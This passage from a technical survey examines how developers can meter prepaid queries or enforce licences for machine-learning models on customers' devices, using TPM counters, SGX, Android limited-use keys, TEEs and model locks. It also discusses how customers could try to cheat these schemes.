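To support the full design, TPM 1.2 needed the new hash-tree command, a count-limit field in its keys and encrypted data, and a check of that limit in the signing and decryption commands. Tate wrote the hash-tree command for a software TPM simulator in 2012. His *Hashtree Plugin for Virtual Monotonic Counters* also lets a full tree grow by making it the left half of a larger one. A 2008 US patent application by Challener, Hoff and Rivera, *System and method for TPM key security based on use count*, also describes a TPM key with a fixed number of uses.

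The chip's successor, TPM 2.0, keeps its counters in the chip's memory instead of in a tree. Sarmenta and colleagues had considered this option and expected it to be faster and more reliable, but the chip's memory would limit the number of counters. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) describes 64-bit counters that software can create as needed until the memory runs out, without the old rule of one per restart. A customer cannot reset a counter by deleting and recreating it, because the new one starts above any value the old one reached.

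TPM 2.0 also offers a faster type of counter, but it is a poor choice for prepaid queries. The chip keeps the counter's current value in working memory and saves it only occasionally. After a sudden loss of power, the chip restarts the counter at the highest value it could have reached. In the specification's example, a counter saved at 95,137 restarts at 98,303, so a customer with 1,000 queries left would lose them all.

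By itself, neither type of counter limits how many times a key can be used. A developer can set a rule that the chip may use a key only while a counter is below 1,000, but the chip does not raise the counter when it checks the rule. A customer who controls the software would never raise it.

TPM 2.0 has another feature that does count uses, under the unhelpful name of "PIN Pass index". This is a slot in the chip's memory that holds a password, a count and a limit. Whenever somebody gives the correct password, the chip raises the count, and once the count reaches the limit it stops accepting the password. The developer can require this password for every use of a particular key. It doesn't have to be secret, since it serves only to make the chip count. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a decryption key for protected content, which is very close to what Sarmenta and colleagues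 had proposed. According to the version list in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* and the specification's change history, the feature arrived between the editions of October 2014 and September 2016. (Android offers single-use keys on some phones.)

The chip still does not count and use the key in one indivisible step. The software first sends a command that gives the password, which raises the count, and then a second command that uses the key. *TPM2 regression test* (Goldman, 2016), an IBM test script, sets the limit to one, gives the password successfully, tries again and fails, and then uses the permission it has already obtained in a separate command. The order matters more to a seller than the number of steps, because the count goes up first and a customer who cuts the power between the two commands loses a use and gains nothing.

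The customer might try to use one permission several times. The Trusted Computing Group blocked one way of doing this by making the chip withhold the reusable ticket that it can issue for other passwords. Goldman's script gets a new permission before each further use, even within the same session, which suggests that one permission covers only one use. A developer would want to confirm this on customers' chips.

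The developer also has to control who can write to the slot. Anyone with write permission can reset the count to zero, as Goldman's script does repeatedly. The customer may have the right to delete the slot and create an identical one. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that the slot accept its starting values only with a signature from a named party, so that nobody can secretly replace it. If the developer is that party, a replacement slot is useless without their signature, as long as each signature works for only one write. The developer can then sell more queries by signing a higher limit.

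But the customer can lose their remaining queries by accident. Clearing the TPM, as people sometimes do before reinstalling an operating system or selling a PC, deletes the slots that its owner created. It also replaces the secret behind the chip's storage keys, so a model key encrypted with them can no longer be decrypted. The customer cannot get free queries this way, but would have to ask the developer to restore the ones they paid for, and the developer would have no record of how many were left.

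## The counters in shipped hardware: Intel and Android

The PCs that MLCapsule ran on already had the kind of counter its query budget needed. Intel supplied monotonic counters with its SGX software and had limits on use in mind. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017) gives the example of a media licence that allows a fixed number of playbacks. Intel's developer kit included a sample program that detects when a set number of uses has run out.

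SGX relies for its counters on the management engine, a small separate computer in the PC's chipset that runs Intel's firmware. The design uses a hash tree like that of Sarmenta and colleagues. An enclave written by Intel keeps all the counters in a database outside the engine, which stores only the tree's root. If the enclave finds that it can no longer trust the database, it starts a new one, and all existing counters are lost. Each counter has a unique identifier, so a customer who lost one could not create a replacement and would lose their remaining queries.

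### Speed and wear

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) found that raising one of these counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the PC model, and reading one took 60 to 140. MLCapsule's enclave took 427 milliseconds to classify an image with MobileNet, so raising the counter for every image would add roughly 20 to 60 per cent to the processing time. The TPM that Sarmenta and colleagues tested was much slower, with 2.1 seconds between increments.

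The counters are also stored in flash memory, which wears out with repeated writes. Matetic and colleagues found that about 1.05 million writes made the counter memory unusable. An enclave that raised its counter every 250 milliseconds would reach that number in a few days, and one that did so every minute would take two years. At one write per query, 1.05 million writes would cover 1,050 packages of 1,000 queries, worth $1,575 at Google's old price. A PC that classified images around the clock would make that many queries in about a week. All the enclaves on a PC depend on the same stored root, so one busy program could wear out the counters of all the others.

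Matetic and colleagues also worried that the counters were stored on a flash chip outside the processor. The chip, which also holds the PC's startup software, is a passive component with no defenses of its own, so someone who opens the PC can attack it more easily than the processor. Removing the motherboard battery or reinstalling Intel's SGX software deleted all the counters. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the counter service would work again, which is awkward for a product sold as working offline.

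Intel set a stricter limit for applets, small programs that run inside the management engine. According to Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, each applet may change its counter up to 100 times in one period, to reduce wear on the flash memory. A new period begins when the PC restarts, or 24 hours after the last change. A customer whose applet counted every query could make 100 queries before restarting the PC or waiting a day, and would need ten such periods to use up a package of 1,000. At 100 changes a day, the flash would take nearly 29 years to reach 1.05 million writes.

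On some PCs, clearing the motherboard's settings resets the applet counter to zero instead of deleting it. Suppose the meter starts at zero with 1,000 queries, and the customer saves that first file. After using the queries, they can clear the settings and restore the file, which will match the counter again. The developer can prevent this by starting the meter at one and treating zero as a sign of a reset. On some PCs without a coin battery, Intel does not protect the counter against replay, so the applet has to check what kind of PC it is running on.

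### Several machines instead of one

Matetic and colleagues concluded that "a single platform cannot efficiently prevent rollback". In their system, ROTE, an enclave sends its new counter value to enclaves on other machines whenever it changes its stored data. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from them and rejects any file with an older one.

Some of those machines may be switched off, and an attacker may have broken into others. To tolerate *u* unreachable machines and *f* compromised ones, ROTE needs a group of n = f + 2u + 1, so tolerating one of each takes four machines. The enclave waits until three of the four have confirmed its new value, and after a restart it asks any three for the latest value. Any two sets of three share at least two machines. The attacker controls at most one of these, so at least one honest machine reports the latest value.

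On a local network, an update took only 1 to 2 milliseconds and did not wear out flash memory. Between distant machines, it took hundreds of milliseconds or more.

An offline laptop can't reach the other machines in its group, so its enclave would have to either wait for a connection or trust the file on its own disk. Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat ROTE by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. A customer with four laptops at home can do this to return the balance to 1,000. To prevent it, the developer would have to approve each new group online, or put machines belonging to different customers in the same group.

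The conclusion about single machines is probably too pessimistic for prepaid queries. Matetic and colleagues had in mind applications such as financial services, which may update their records many times a second. A customer who asks 100 questions a day would barely notice a quarter-second delay, and would replace the PC long before its flash wore out.

### What is left of Intel's counters

Intel then withdrew the counters from most of the machines that still had SGX. In an August 2021 support article, *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, it told developers that it had removed the counter service from Linux, starting with version 2.9 of its developer kit. The service remained available on Windows 10. Servers never had the counters, because server hardware lacks the Intel enclave that manages them.

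New consumer PCs have no SGX, so SGX and its counters now exist together only on older PCs running Windows. Even on those PCs, the counters may not work after a fresh installation. Intel's counter enclave needs a certificate from an Intel server and gets it by signing with Enhanced Privacy ID, but Intel has closed the attestation service for that scheme.

Intel mentions the TPM as an option for developers who still need a counter. The enclave cannot access the chip directly, so it sends requests through an ordinary program outside the enclave. A customer controls that program on their own PC and could make it return an old answer, so the enclave has to require a signature on a fresh random number, as in the digital-cash scheme.

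### Android's limited-use keys

Android runs on most of the phones that a developer's customers might own, and it uses a TEE to hold cryptographic keys. KeyMint is the interface through which Android has the secure hardware create and use these keys. Since 2021, KeyMint has included a tag, USAGE_COUNT_LIMIT, that lets an app limit how many times a key may be used. If the limit is one, the key can be the kind of count-limited key that Sarmenta and colleagues proposed for the TPM.

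Hardware usually doesn't enforce limits above one use. *Add limited use keys related tag into KeyMint aidl*, by the Google engineer Qi Wu, defines the tag for limited-use keys and states that no TEE is expected to enforce a count above one in hardware, "due to limited resources of secure storage". Some TEEs can therefore enforce a limit of one, but Android's own software has to enforce a limit of 1,000.

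The difference comes from how phones store keys. KeyMint returns each key to Android as an encrypted file, which a customer could copy and restore. To stop an old copy from working, the TEE needs a record in a small area of protected storage. For a single-use key, that record only has to show whether the key still exists, but for a limit of 1,000 uses, the TEE has to update a count after every use. Android already had a name for the simpler ability, "rollback resistance". The Android Open Source Project's *KeyMint functions* explains that hardware has this ability if a deleted key can never work again. One of Android's tests, in the copy of the code kept by the phone-software maker e Foundation, requires any TEE with rollback resistance to enforce single-use keys too.

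Protected storage and memory can be very scarce. An older Android feature limits how many times the system may use a key between restarts. The Android Open Source Project requires the secure hardware to track at least four such keys and does not let apps create them.

When software enforces the limit, Keystore, the Android service that manages keys, stores the count in a database. In OmniROM's *Keystore 2.0*, a copy of Google's code, the secure hardware first completes the operation, such as decrypting a file. Keystore then lowers the count by one and, if that succeeds, gives the result to the app. If the phone crashes before the count changes, an honest customer gets no result but loses no use. But a customer who controls the operating system can read the result before Keystore lowers the count, or change the number in the database.

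Getting that control is harder on a phone than on a PC, where the customer is normally the administrator. Android ties every key to the key that signed the operating system and to whether the phone is locked against modified systems. If the customer unlocks the phone or installs an altered system, the old keys stop working. The Android Open Source Project says this is meant to make software-enforced limits more valuable. To cheat, the customer has to exploit a security hole in the original system while leaving it installed. Many customers would give up, though someone may publish a tool that does it for them.

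An app can check which kind of enforcement a phone has by using two feature flags added in *Limited use key* (Wu, 2021). `single_use_key` means that the hardware can enforce a limit of one but nothing higher, and `limited_use_key` means that it can enforce any limit. If a phone has neither flag, software enforces all limits. Android's instructions for app developers, also in e Foundation's copy, describe the same three cases, so Google allowed for phones with better enforcement than Wu expected.

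A developer should rely on attestation rather than the flags alone, because the operating system reports the flags and a customer who controls it can change them. KeyMint must include the usage limit in the key's attestation record, along with whether hardware or software enforces it. The developer can check this record at purchase, before sending anything valuable. Some phones' hardware cannot enforce any limit, so the developer would also need to sell those customers something else or turn them away.

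If the hardware enforces only single-use keys, the developer could still sell 1,000 queries as ten batches of 100. The phone creates ten single-use keys, and the developer checks their attestation records and encrypts the model's key separately for each one. Unlocking a batch destroys one of the keys. This is a reasonable substitute for a counter if the phone has room for ten such keys. But like the TPM version, it works only if the unlocked model stays in a protected environment.

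### Limits on time

Keys on Android can also have an expiry date, which would suit a developer selling 30 days of unlimited use. But the secure hardware usually gets the date from the ordinary operating system, so the Android Open Source Project considers it unlikely that hardware will enforce expiry. An offline phone cannot enforce expiry in hardware because the TEE would have to get the time from a trusted server, using a fresh challenge to prevent replay of an old reply.

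Intel's counter service was an exception because, as Cen and Zhang explain, the management engine has a protected clock that runs on the motherboard's battery. The clock does not keep the date, but an enclave can use it to measure the seconds since an earlier reading. A developer could record a reading at purchase and end the licence 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) later. If somebody removes the battery, the clock restarts with a new identifier. The enclave can detect the restart but not how much time went unrecorded, so it has to end the licence early or prompt the customer to go online.

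### Ten queries for each write

A developer who cannot write to the counter often enough to record every query can let each write cover several. If a device's flash is rated for 10,000 writes and a customer buys 100,000 queries, each write has to cover ten.

The enclave can charge for the ten queries before answering them. It lowers the stored balance from 100,000 to 99,990, then keeps track of the ten in its working memory. The customer loses seven queries if the power fails after the third answer, and all ten if it fails immediately after the write. The average loss over many random power cuts would be five or six queries. Ten queries cost 1.5 cents at Google's old price, so a seller could afford to add a few hundred extra queries to every package and ignore complaints.

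If the enclave charges afterwards, it answers ten queries and then lowers the balance. An honest customer never loses a query this way, but a cheat can take the ten answers and cut the power before the enclave saves the new balance. They can also stop and restart the enclave from the operating system, which they control. Each interruption gives away only ten queries, but the cheat can repeat it indefinitely. Charging afterwards therefore sets no limit in practice, so the seller has to charge first.

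Customers need not lose any queries when they close the app normally. Before it stops, the enclave can seal a file that records the seven unused queries and the current counter value. When it next starts, it raises the counter before answering, so the file works only once. But every session then uses at least one write. A customer who paid for 100,000 queries but asked only one per session would exhaust the flash after 10,000. The developer could cancel the unused part of a batch when the app closes, or keep the enclave running in the background as long as possible.

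### A protocol that forgives a crash

Charging first does not help the enclave distinguish a crash from an attack when the counter has moved but the new file is missing. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system for training models on sensitive data, such as health records.

Their system also has a budget, but it limits privacy loss. The system adds random noise to its results so that they reveal little about any one person. Someone who could repeat a computation many times with fresh noise would average the noise away, so each computation uses up part of a fixed budget. An attacker who restores an old file gets the used budget back, just as a customer would get back used queries.

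MammothDP does not use a number to mark the latest file. It uses a tag, which is a hash of the previous tag and the new input. The TPM stores the current tag, and the sealed file contains a copy. Applied to a query meter, with a customer who has 900 queries left and submits a photograph of a cat, the steps would be:

| Moment | Sealed file on disk | Tag in the TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the query | 900 queries, tag A | A |
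| Enclave has saved the photograph and updated the TPM | 900 queries, tag A | B = hash(A, cat) |
| Enclave has computed the answer and saved the new balance | 899 queries, tag B | B |

Suppose the power fails while the enclave is computing the answer. The file contains A and the TPM contains B, so the normal check fails. A recovery routine hashes A with the saved photograph. The result is B, which proves that this photograph was the last input, and the enclave processes it again. If the customer substitutes another photograph, the hash doesn't match B and the enclave stops. An older file fails both checks.

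The customer can therefore repeat the interrupted query but cannot exchange it for another, so neither side loses anything. This works only if the repeat gives the same answer. MammothDP fixes its random seed in advance, and a language model would need a fixed seed too. Otherwise the customer could keep crashing the machine to get different answers to the same query while paying for only one.

The enclave could save flash by hashing ten photographs into a single tag, but the customer would then have to submit all ten together. That works for an album but not for a conversation, where each question depends on the last answer.

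Kirschte and colleagues built this on server processors from Intel and AMD, using a TPM 2.0 chip. Rollback protection took 5.0 seconds for each training call and another 5.0 seconds to recover from a crash. Sealing and unsealing took a thousandth of a second each. Most of the 5 seconds was spent authenticating the TPM's messages and checking their random numbers, which is necessary because the counter and the enclave are in separate chips. Five seconds is about twelve times as long as MLCapsule's enclave needed to classify an image, so this protocol too suits only slow models or batches.

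They updated the TPM before the computation to avoid a weakness in an earlier system, ElephantDP, which updated it afterwards. An attacker could start a computation, time it and stop it before ElephantDP saved anything, as often as they liked. The timings alone could reveal private data. A query seller has less reason to worry about this, because the customer is paying for the answer. ElephantDP releases a result only after recording it, and its saved file includes the result. If a meter did the same, a customer who interrupted a query would get no answer, but one whose PC crashed after the charge could still collect the answer.

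ElephantDP's order may also be safer against clones. ElephantDP assumes storage that accepts a new value only if it is exactly one higher than the old one. Kirschte and colleagues dropped this requirement so that their protocol would work with a TPM's simple read and write commands. Their security analysis covers old files and tampering with the TPM, but not two copies of the program running at once. A customer could apparently start two copies, pause each one after it has checked the tag, and let both continue with different photographs. Both would answer, but the second copy's balance would overwrite the first's, so only one query would be counted. With ElephantDP's rule, the storage would reject the second copy's write.

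## Offline Model Guard and later systems for phones: a licence as a withheld key

In *Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020), the customer's phone stores an encrypted model, and the vendor sends the decryption key each time the phone starts the protected program that runs the model. To end a licence, the vendor stops sending the key. The phone stores no usage balance, so the customer has no old balance to restore.

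Bayerl and colleagues designed Offline Model Guard for speech recognition on phones, with the same aims as MLCapsule. SGX was unsuitable because most phones have Arm processors, which lack it, and because it gives an enclave no protected connection to a microphone.

### Three phases on an Arm chip

TrustZone, Arm's usual TEE, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world for a few trusted programs, such as those that hold keys. The normal world cannot read the secure world's memory. But programs inside the secure world are poorly isolated from each other, so each new one puts the rest at risk, and most phone makers restrict who may add one.

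Offline Model Guard gets around this with SANCTUARY, an earlier design that creates enclaves outside the secure world. SANCTUARY takes one processor core away from the operating system and uses TrustZone's memory controls to reserve a region of memory for that core alone.

In the preparation phase, the phone loads the enclave's program into the reserved memory, and SANCTUARY computes the program's hash. The program contains no secrets, so the vendor can publish its source code. SANCTUARY also gives the enclave a public and a private key. The user and the vendor each receive an attestation with the hash, and the vendor's copy includes the enclave's public key. The vendor combines this public key with a nonce, a number used only once, to derive a secret key for this enclave and this version of the model. The vendor encrypts the model with the secret key and sends the encrypted model to the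 phone, which saves it in ordinary storage.

The vendor enforces the licence during the initialisation phase. If the customer has a valid licence, the vendor sends the secret key and the enclave decrypts the model. Otherwise the vendor withholds the key, and the customer cannot use the encrypted file.

In the operation phase, the user speaks and the enclave returns the text without contacting the vendor. Between queries, the enclave gives its processor core back to the operating system, but the memory containing the decrypted model stays locked, so the next query can start without a new key.

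The nonce prevents customers from going back to an old version of the model. Suppose version 1 included a feature that the vendor now sells separately, and a customer keeps a copy of the version 1 file and restores it after the update. Version 2 has a new nonce and therefore a different key, so the key the vendor now sends does not open the old file.

This works only if the enclave erases each key when it stops, and if the customer cannot record the message containing a key and replay it later. Bayerl and colleagues specify only that the vendor sends the key securely. A connection that uses new encryption keys every time, as secure websites do, would be enough to prevent replay.

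Bayerl and colleagues tested the system on a development board similar to a phone, because phone makers' restrictions would have prevented them from installing SANCTUARY on a real one. Their 49 kB model recognised ten spoken words, such as "left" and "stop". It identified 75 of 100 one-second recordings correctly, with or without protection. Processing all 100 took 387 milliseconds in the enclave, about 2% longer than the 379 milliseconds outside it. These times exclude fetching sound from the microphone, which requires switching to the secure world, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds, and then switching back.

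They assume that the customer controls the operating system but does not attack the hardware, for example by measuring the chip's physical behaviour to work out its keys. A customer who extracted the key or the decrypted weights could run the model without the vendor.

### What a withheld key limits

The vendor controls whether the enclave starts, but not how many queries it answers after that. At the prototype's speed, an enclave could classify about 22 million recordings a day on one key. If the vendor ends a licence on 1 March, an enclave that started on 28 February keeps working until it restarts. Most phones eventually restart because of an update or a flat battery, but a customer who wants to keep the model can leave an old phone plugged in.

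*SecureLease* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) raises the same objection to an Intel feature that decrypts a program inside an enclave after a server approves it. The server approves it only once, and the customer can keep using the decrypted program. To make the licence expire, the developer has to put the licence check inside the protected program.

Still, withholding the key prevents the rollback attack that defeated MLCapsule's budget, because the old files are useless without a new key. A customer who starts a second enclave must also request a second key, which the vendor can refuse or charge for. The vendor keeps the record of what each customer has received on its server, where the customer cannot roll it back.

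The phone must connect to the vendor every time it starts the model, so a customer whose phone restarts on a long flight cannot use the model until they land. The vendor also learns from each request when the customer is using the model. Bayerl and colleagues say that users do not want to be traceable from one session to the next, but a vendor that checks individual licences has to recognise the customer.

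### A key per session, per day or per thousand queries

A developer could keep this basic design and add a rule to the enclave's program that sets when it must erase its key and request a new one.

| New key | What the device needs | What a cheat can get | What an honest customer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session | Only the enclave | Unlimited queries until the next restart | All use after an offline restart |
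| Each day | A clock the customer cannot control | As many queries as the device can compute in a day | All use on a day without a connection |
| Every 1,000 queries | A count in the enclave's working memory | No unpaid queries | Up to 999 paid queries in a crash, and all use until they reconnect |

A daily key limits use better when the model is slow. A language model that takes half a minute per answer can give at most 2,880 answers a day, so a daily fee would limit use fairly well. The small speech model could give up to 22 million answers a day.

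But the enclave has to detect when the day is over, and the customer controls the ordinary clock. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker who runs the operating system can change a timer's value or speed, or delay the reply when an enclave requests the time from a TPM. Its solution relies on the operating system being able to tamper with the processor's timer only when it interrupts the enclave. The enclave detects interruptions and checks the timer after each one.

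T-Lease would be hard to use for a daily key on a phone because it depends on two Intel features, and its timer is reliable only while the enclave runs without interruption. Offline Model Guard's enclave gives up its processor core between queries, so it would be unable to track time reliably for most of the day.

If the vendor issues a new key for every 1,000 queries, the enclave can enforce the limit without a clock or hardware counter. It can keep the count in ordinary working memory because a restart erases the key along with the count, and restoring old files doesn't recover either. After a restart, the customer has to request another key and pay for another 1,000 queries.

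Before a planned shutdown, the enclave could erase the key and then report its unused queries to the vendor for a credit. If it reported first, the customer could block the shutdown and use the same queries twice. An enclave that crashes sends no report, but the vendor could still refund the occasional lost batch, since it could see from its server records which customers seem to crash after every purchase.

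Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a similar design for a regulator that wants to control the use of AI chips. Each licence names one chip and allows a number of clock cycles, such as 10¹⁵, which would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 GHz. The chip counts its cycles and stops when the allowance runs out. Each licence also has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has used before.

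A chip without secure storage cannot remember those licence numbers after a restart. Petrie proposes that it send the regulator a request containing random data each time it starts, so that an old authorisation does not work again. As in Offline Model Guard, this replaces a stored counter with the need for a connection. Even if the chip can store licence numbers securely, switching it off forfeits whatever is left of the current licence unless it can also store the remaining allowance securely.

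The storage could be fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare ones. If a query seller burned one fuse for every 1,000 queries, 100 spare fuses would cover 100,000 queries over the life of the device, and the device would not need to connect between batches.

Customers might also stockpile licences. This is a serious problem for a regulator, because the owner could keep using the chips after the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Stockpiling would matter less to a seller of prepaid queries, who has already been paid. But if the seller suspects a customer of using the answers to train a copy of the model, it cannot take back the batches of queries already on the device.

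The best batch size therefore depends on the customer. Kumar and colleagues found that one remote attestation took 3 to 4 seconds, far too long to repeat for every use of a short program, so their server hands out allowances in advance, taking into account expected demand, the network and the chance that the machine will crash. Presumably it should give large batches to reliable laptops with poor connections and small batches to laptops that crash every day.

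### Larger models in protected memory

Offline Model Guard's 2% slowdown, measured on a 49 kB model, is a poor guide to the slowdown for a language model, which may be 100,000 times larger. Running a language model in TrustZone's secure world is difficult because existing implementations often have little memory. *GuaranTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 16 to 64 MB for OP-TEE, a widely used implementation.

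Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes this limit. It runs programs in "realms", protected virtual machines that can use as much memory as the device has to spare. The hypervisor, the software that divides the device's resources among virtual machines, can give a realm memory or shut the realm down, but cannot read its contents.

Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, ran eight models in realms, ranging from a 9 MB image network to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. Realms needed 17 to 22% more instructions than ordinary virtual machines. TinyLlama took about 97 billion instructions per request in a realm, compared with 82 billion in an ordinary virtual machine.

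The 17 to 22% figure is the increase in instructions executed, and the slowdown on a real phone could be quite different. No processor with CCA was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues counted instructions on Arm's simulator, which does not accurately reproduce the time a chip spends waiting for memory. Language models spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. The tests also used only the main processor, because CCA did not yet let realms use graphics chips or AI accelerators securely.

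The GuaranTEE tests in 2024 found an overhead of 62% for the image network MobileNet, compared with 21% in 2025. Most of this drop seems to come from a higher count for the ordinary virtual machine, not from faster realms. The realm needed 362 million instructions in 2024 and 352 million in 2025, while the ordinary virtual machine's count rose from 222 to 289 million. The 2024 count for the ordinary machine also varied a lot between runs, and Siby and colleagues had to estimate it by subtracting the simulator's background activity.

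Neither team built a meter, but both suggest that the provider could include a time limit or a maximum number of queries in the realm's code. At the limit, the code would ask the hypervisor to shut the realm down. The customer may control the hypervisor, so the realm should also stop answering by itself. The count would have to survive restarts, unless the provider released the model again after each one. In both designs, the provider sends the model after checking the realm's attestation. Sending TinyLlama's 1.2 GB at every start would be wasteful, so a developer would do better to leave an encrypted copy on the device and send only the key.

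### FlexServe: an 8-billion-parameter model on a phone-class board

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs much larger language models with today's TrustZone. The researchers tested it on a development board with 16 GB of memory and a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for AI calculations. The largest model they tested was Llama 3.1 8B, which takes up 7.5 GB when compressed as in their tests.

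TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory. To reserve 8 GB, the board first had to move other programs' data, which took 6.4 seconds. The secure world also could not normally use the NPU, and without it the calculations for a 128-token prompt took 30 seconds instead of 1.9.

FlexServe adds a small monitor beneath the operating system that can hide individual pages of memory from it. These pages don't have to be next to each other, so reserving 8 GB takes only 0.6 seconds. If other apps run short of memory, the operating system can ask for pages back, and FlexServe erases the weights before returning them. The monitor can also switch the NPU between protected and ordinary use in 0.2 milliseconds. (*TZ-LLM* (2025), an earlier TrustZone design, also shares the NPU, but it hides the delay in reserving memory by overlapping it with other work.)

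On average, FlexServe produced its first token 10 times faster than a simple protected system using TrustZone and 2.4 times faster than an improved version that used the NPU. It generated the rest of its answer about 3% more slowly than an unprotected system, a large improvement on MLCapsule, which decrypted its weights again for every query. FlexServe decrypts them while loading the model, which takes 1.3 seconds of processor time for 8 GB, and can then keep them in protected memory.

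FlexServe hides the model but has no query meter. It logs how often each model runs, but only to decide which ones to keep in memory. It also signs each answer together with the request, so another device can check that the answer is genuine. These signatures would not be enough for billing by themselves, because a customer could withhold them.

For FlexServe, Wu and colleagues assume that the phone starts with an uncompromised operating system, which an attacker then breaks into. With paid usage limits, the attacker is the phone's owner, who might unlock it and install a different system from the start. The developer would therefore need an attestation of how the phone started before releasing a key. FlexServe's program must also carry the phone maker's signature, so an independent developer could not add a meter without the maker's help.

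### VeCoDI: a working meter on a microcontroller

In *VeCoDI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built a per-query meter, but for very small devices such as sensors. Their test board had a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of memory. They encrypted only the last three layers of a 76 KB image-recognition model, about half the model.

For each model, the secure world stores the number of queries used so far and the limit. Suppose a customer has used 100 of 1,000 queries and sends a signed request numbered 101. The secure world checks the signature, then checks that 101 is higher than the last number used and that the customer has not reached the limit. It then runs the model in a region of ordinary memory that no other software can reach, records the number 101 and releases the answer.

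A customer who sends request 101 again gets nothing, because the number is no longer higher than the last one used. Skipping ahead to 500 would only waste their own queries. If they cut the power while the model is running, the count stays at 100 but they receive no answer. Some private data could remain in ordinary memory when the device restarts, so Kiri and colleagues recommend erasing this memory at every startup.

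VeCoDI also lets a developer add queries without ever resetting the count. To sell 500 more queries to a customer whose limit is 1,000, the developer signs a message that sets the limit to 1,500. Using the message twice just sets the limit to 1,500 again. However, the message has no serial number, so if the developer later reduced the limit, the customer could apparently reuse the old message to raise it again.

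In tests, the secure world rejected a repeated request and one made after the budget ran out. A query took 1,161.76 milliseconds with VeCoDI and 1,160.93 without it, a difference of 0.07%. An optional signed proof that the model ran correctly took another 230 milliseconds. The meter counts runs of the program, so a program that handled ten images in one run would use only one query unless the developer changed the counting rule.

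The main weakness is again physical attack. Kiri and colleagues allow for a customer who copies the device's flash storage, but not for one who disturbs the chip's power or timing to make it skip an instruction, most obviously the one that checks the limit.

The meter's basic check does not depend on the size of the model, so it should add little delay to a system such as FlexServe. Storing the count is likely to be harder. VeCoDI assumes that its secure world has storage that survives a restart and that other software cannot change, but Android does not require phones' secure hardware to count the uses of a key beyond the first. On phones without such storage, the developer could release a new key every 1,000 queries and let the vendor's server keep the count.

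## Models that work only with a secret key or a protected part

MLCapsule and FlexServe hide all of a model's weights in protected hardware. A developer can instead alter most of the weights so that they are nearly useless without a small secret, then store them on the customer's ordinary disk, where anyone can copy them. The secret can be a key that the developer gives the customer, or a part of the model that stays inside a TEE.

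### AdaLoc: a lock made of the largest weights

A model lock changes a model's weights so that the model is nearly useless without a secret key. AdaLoc, the lock in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), uses some of the model's own weights as the key. It sums the absolute values of each neuron's weights and picks the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest totals. The developer records the positions and values of these neurons' weights as the key, then sets the weights to zero in the file that customers download. A customer with the key restores the original model by writing the values back.

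The damage from removing 5% of a network builds up from layer to layer. The largest 5% of weights in a layer account for at least 5% of its variance, a measure of how widely the weights spread around zero. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the model's output can vary, and the lock lowers the main part of that limit by at least 5% per layer, or more than 90% over 50 layers. A model with smaller outputs could still rank the right answer first, so the tests are better evidence than this proof that the locked model's answers are wrong.

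In one test, an image model that sorts photographs into 100 categories was right 81.4% of the time with the key and 1.2% without it, while guessing would score 1%. Without the key, a language model that sorts news articles into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%, which is also about what guessing would score.

AdaLoc's main advantage over earlier locks is that it still works after the model is updated. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), which can make a locked model usable without its key. Wang and colleagues locked a model trained on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it to recognise objects in photographs. With three earlier locks, the updated model was right 80 to 93% of the time without the key. With AdaLoc, it was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten categories.

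AdaLoc achieves this by changing only the key weights during an update. The customer keeps the existing file, and the developer sends a new key. For a 5.9 GB model, the key would be roughly 300 MB, which is very large for a key but still a small download. Restricting updates to the key weights can also reduce accuracy for paying customers. In the photograph test, the model with its key scored 91.3%, compared with 94.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. One language model scored 66.2% at judging the mood of tweets, compared with 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, though AdaLoc did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on several image tasks.

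A thief can see which weights are missing because they are all zero. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who retrained the locked model on 20% of the training data. The attacker's best accuracy was 28.3% on pictures of clothing, compared with 92.6% with the key, and 6.1% on the 100-category task, compared with 88.9% with the key.

These figures are encouraging, but the attacks tested were fairly simple. If a developer fine-tuned all the weights of a free public model and then locked it, a thief could fill the gaps with the public model's weights and probably recover much of the accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not try this. They also did not try attacks that exploit how AdaLoc chooses its key, which they leave to future work. They tested only models that sort things into categories, so the results may not carry over to models that write text.

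### SecNeuron: licensing some tasks and not others

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses encryption so that one language model can be sold in several versions. A hospital could buy a version that answers medical questions but can't write code. Every customer downloads the same encrypted file, and their keys determine which parts they can use.

The developer first runs sample data for each task through the model and measures how strongly each neuron responds. A neuron gets a high score for code if it responds strongly to code and weakly to everything else. SecNeuron groups the highest-scoring neurons for each task and encrypts each group with its own key. Neurons that serve both code and health form a separate group, which customers of either task can decrypt. The customer's software removes any neurons it cannot decrypt and runs the rest.

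A second layer of encryption controls who gets the keys. The developer attaches a rule to each key, such as "the customer is a hospital and has a licence", and only a customer whose credentials satisfy the rule can decrypt that key. To add a task later, the developer sends a new credential of 694 bytes instead of another 6.4 GB model. The customer's computer then needs 45 seconds to decrypt the newly licensed neurons, or 167 seconds if it has no list showing which key belongs to which neuron.

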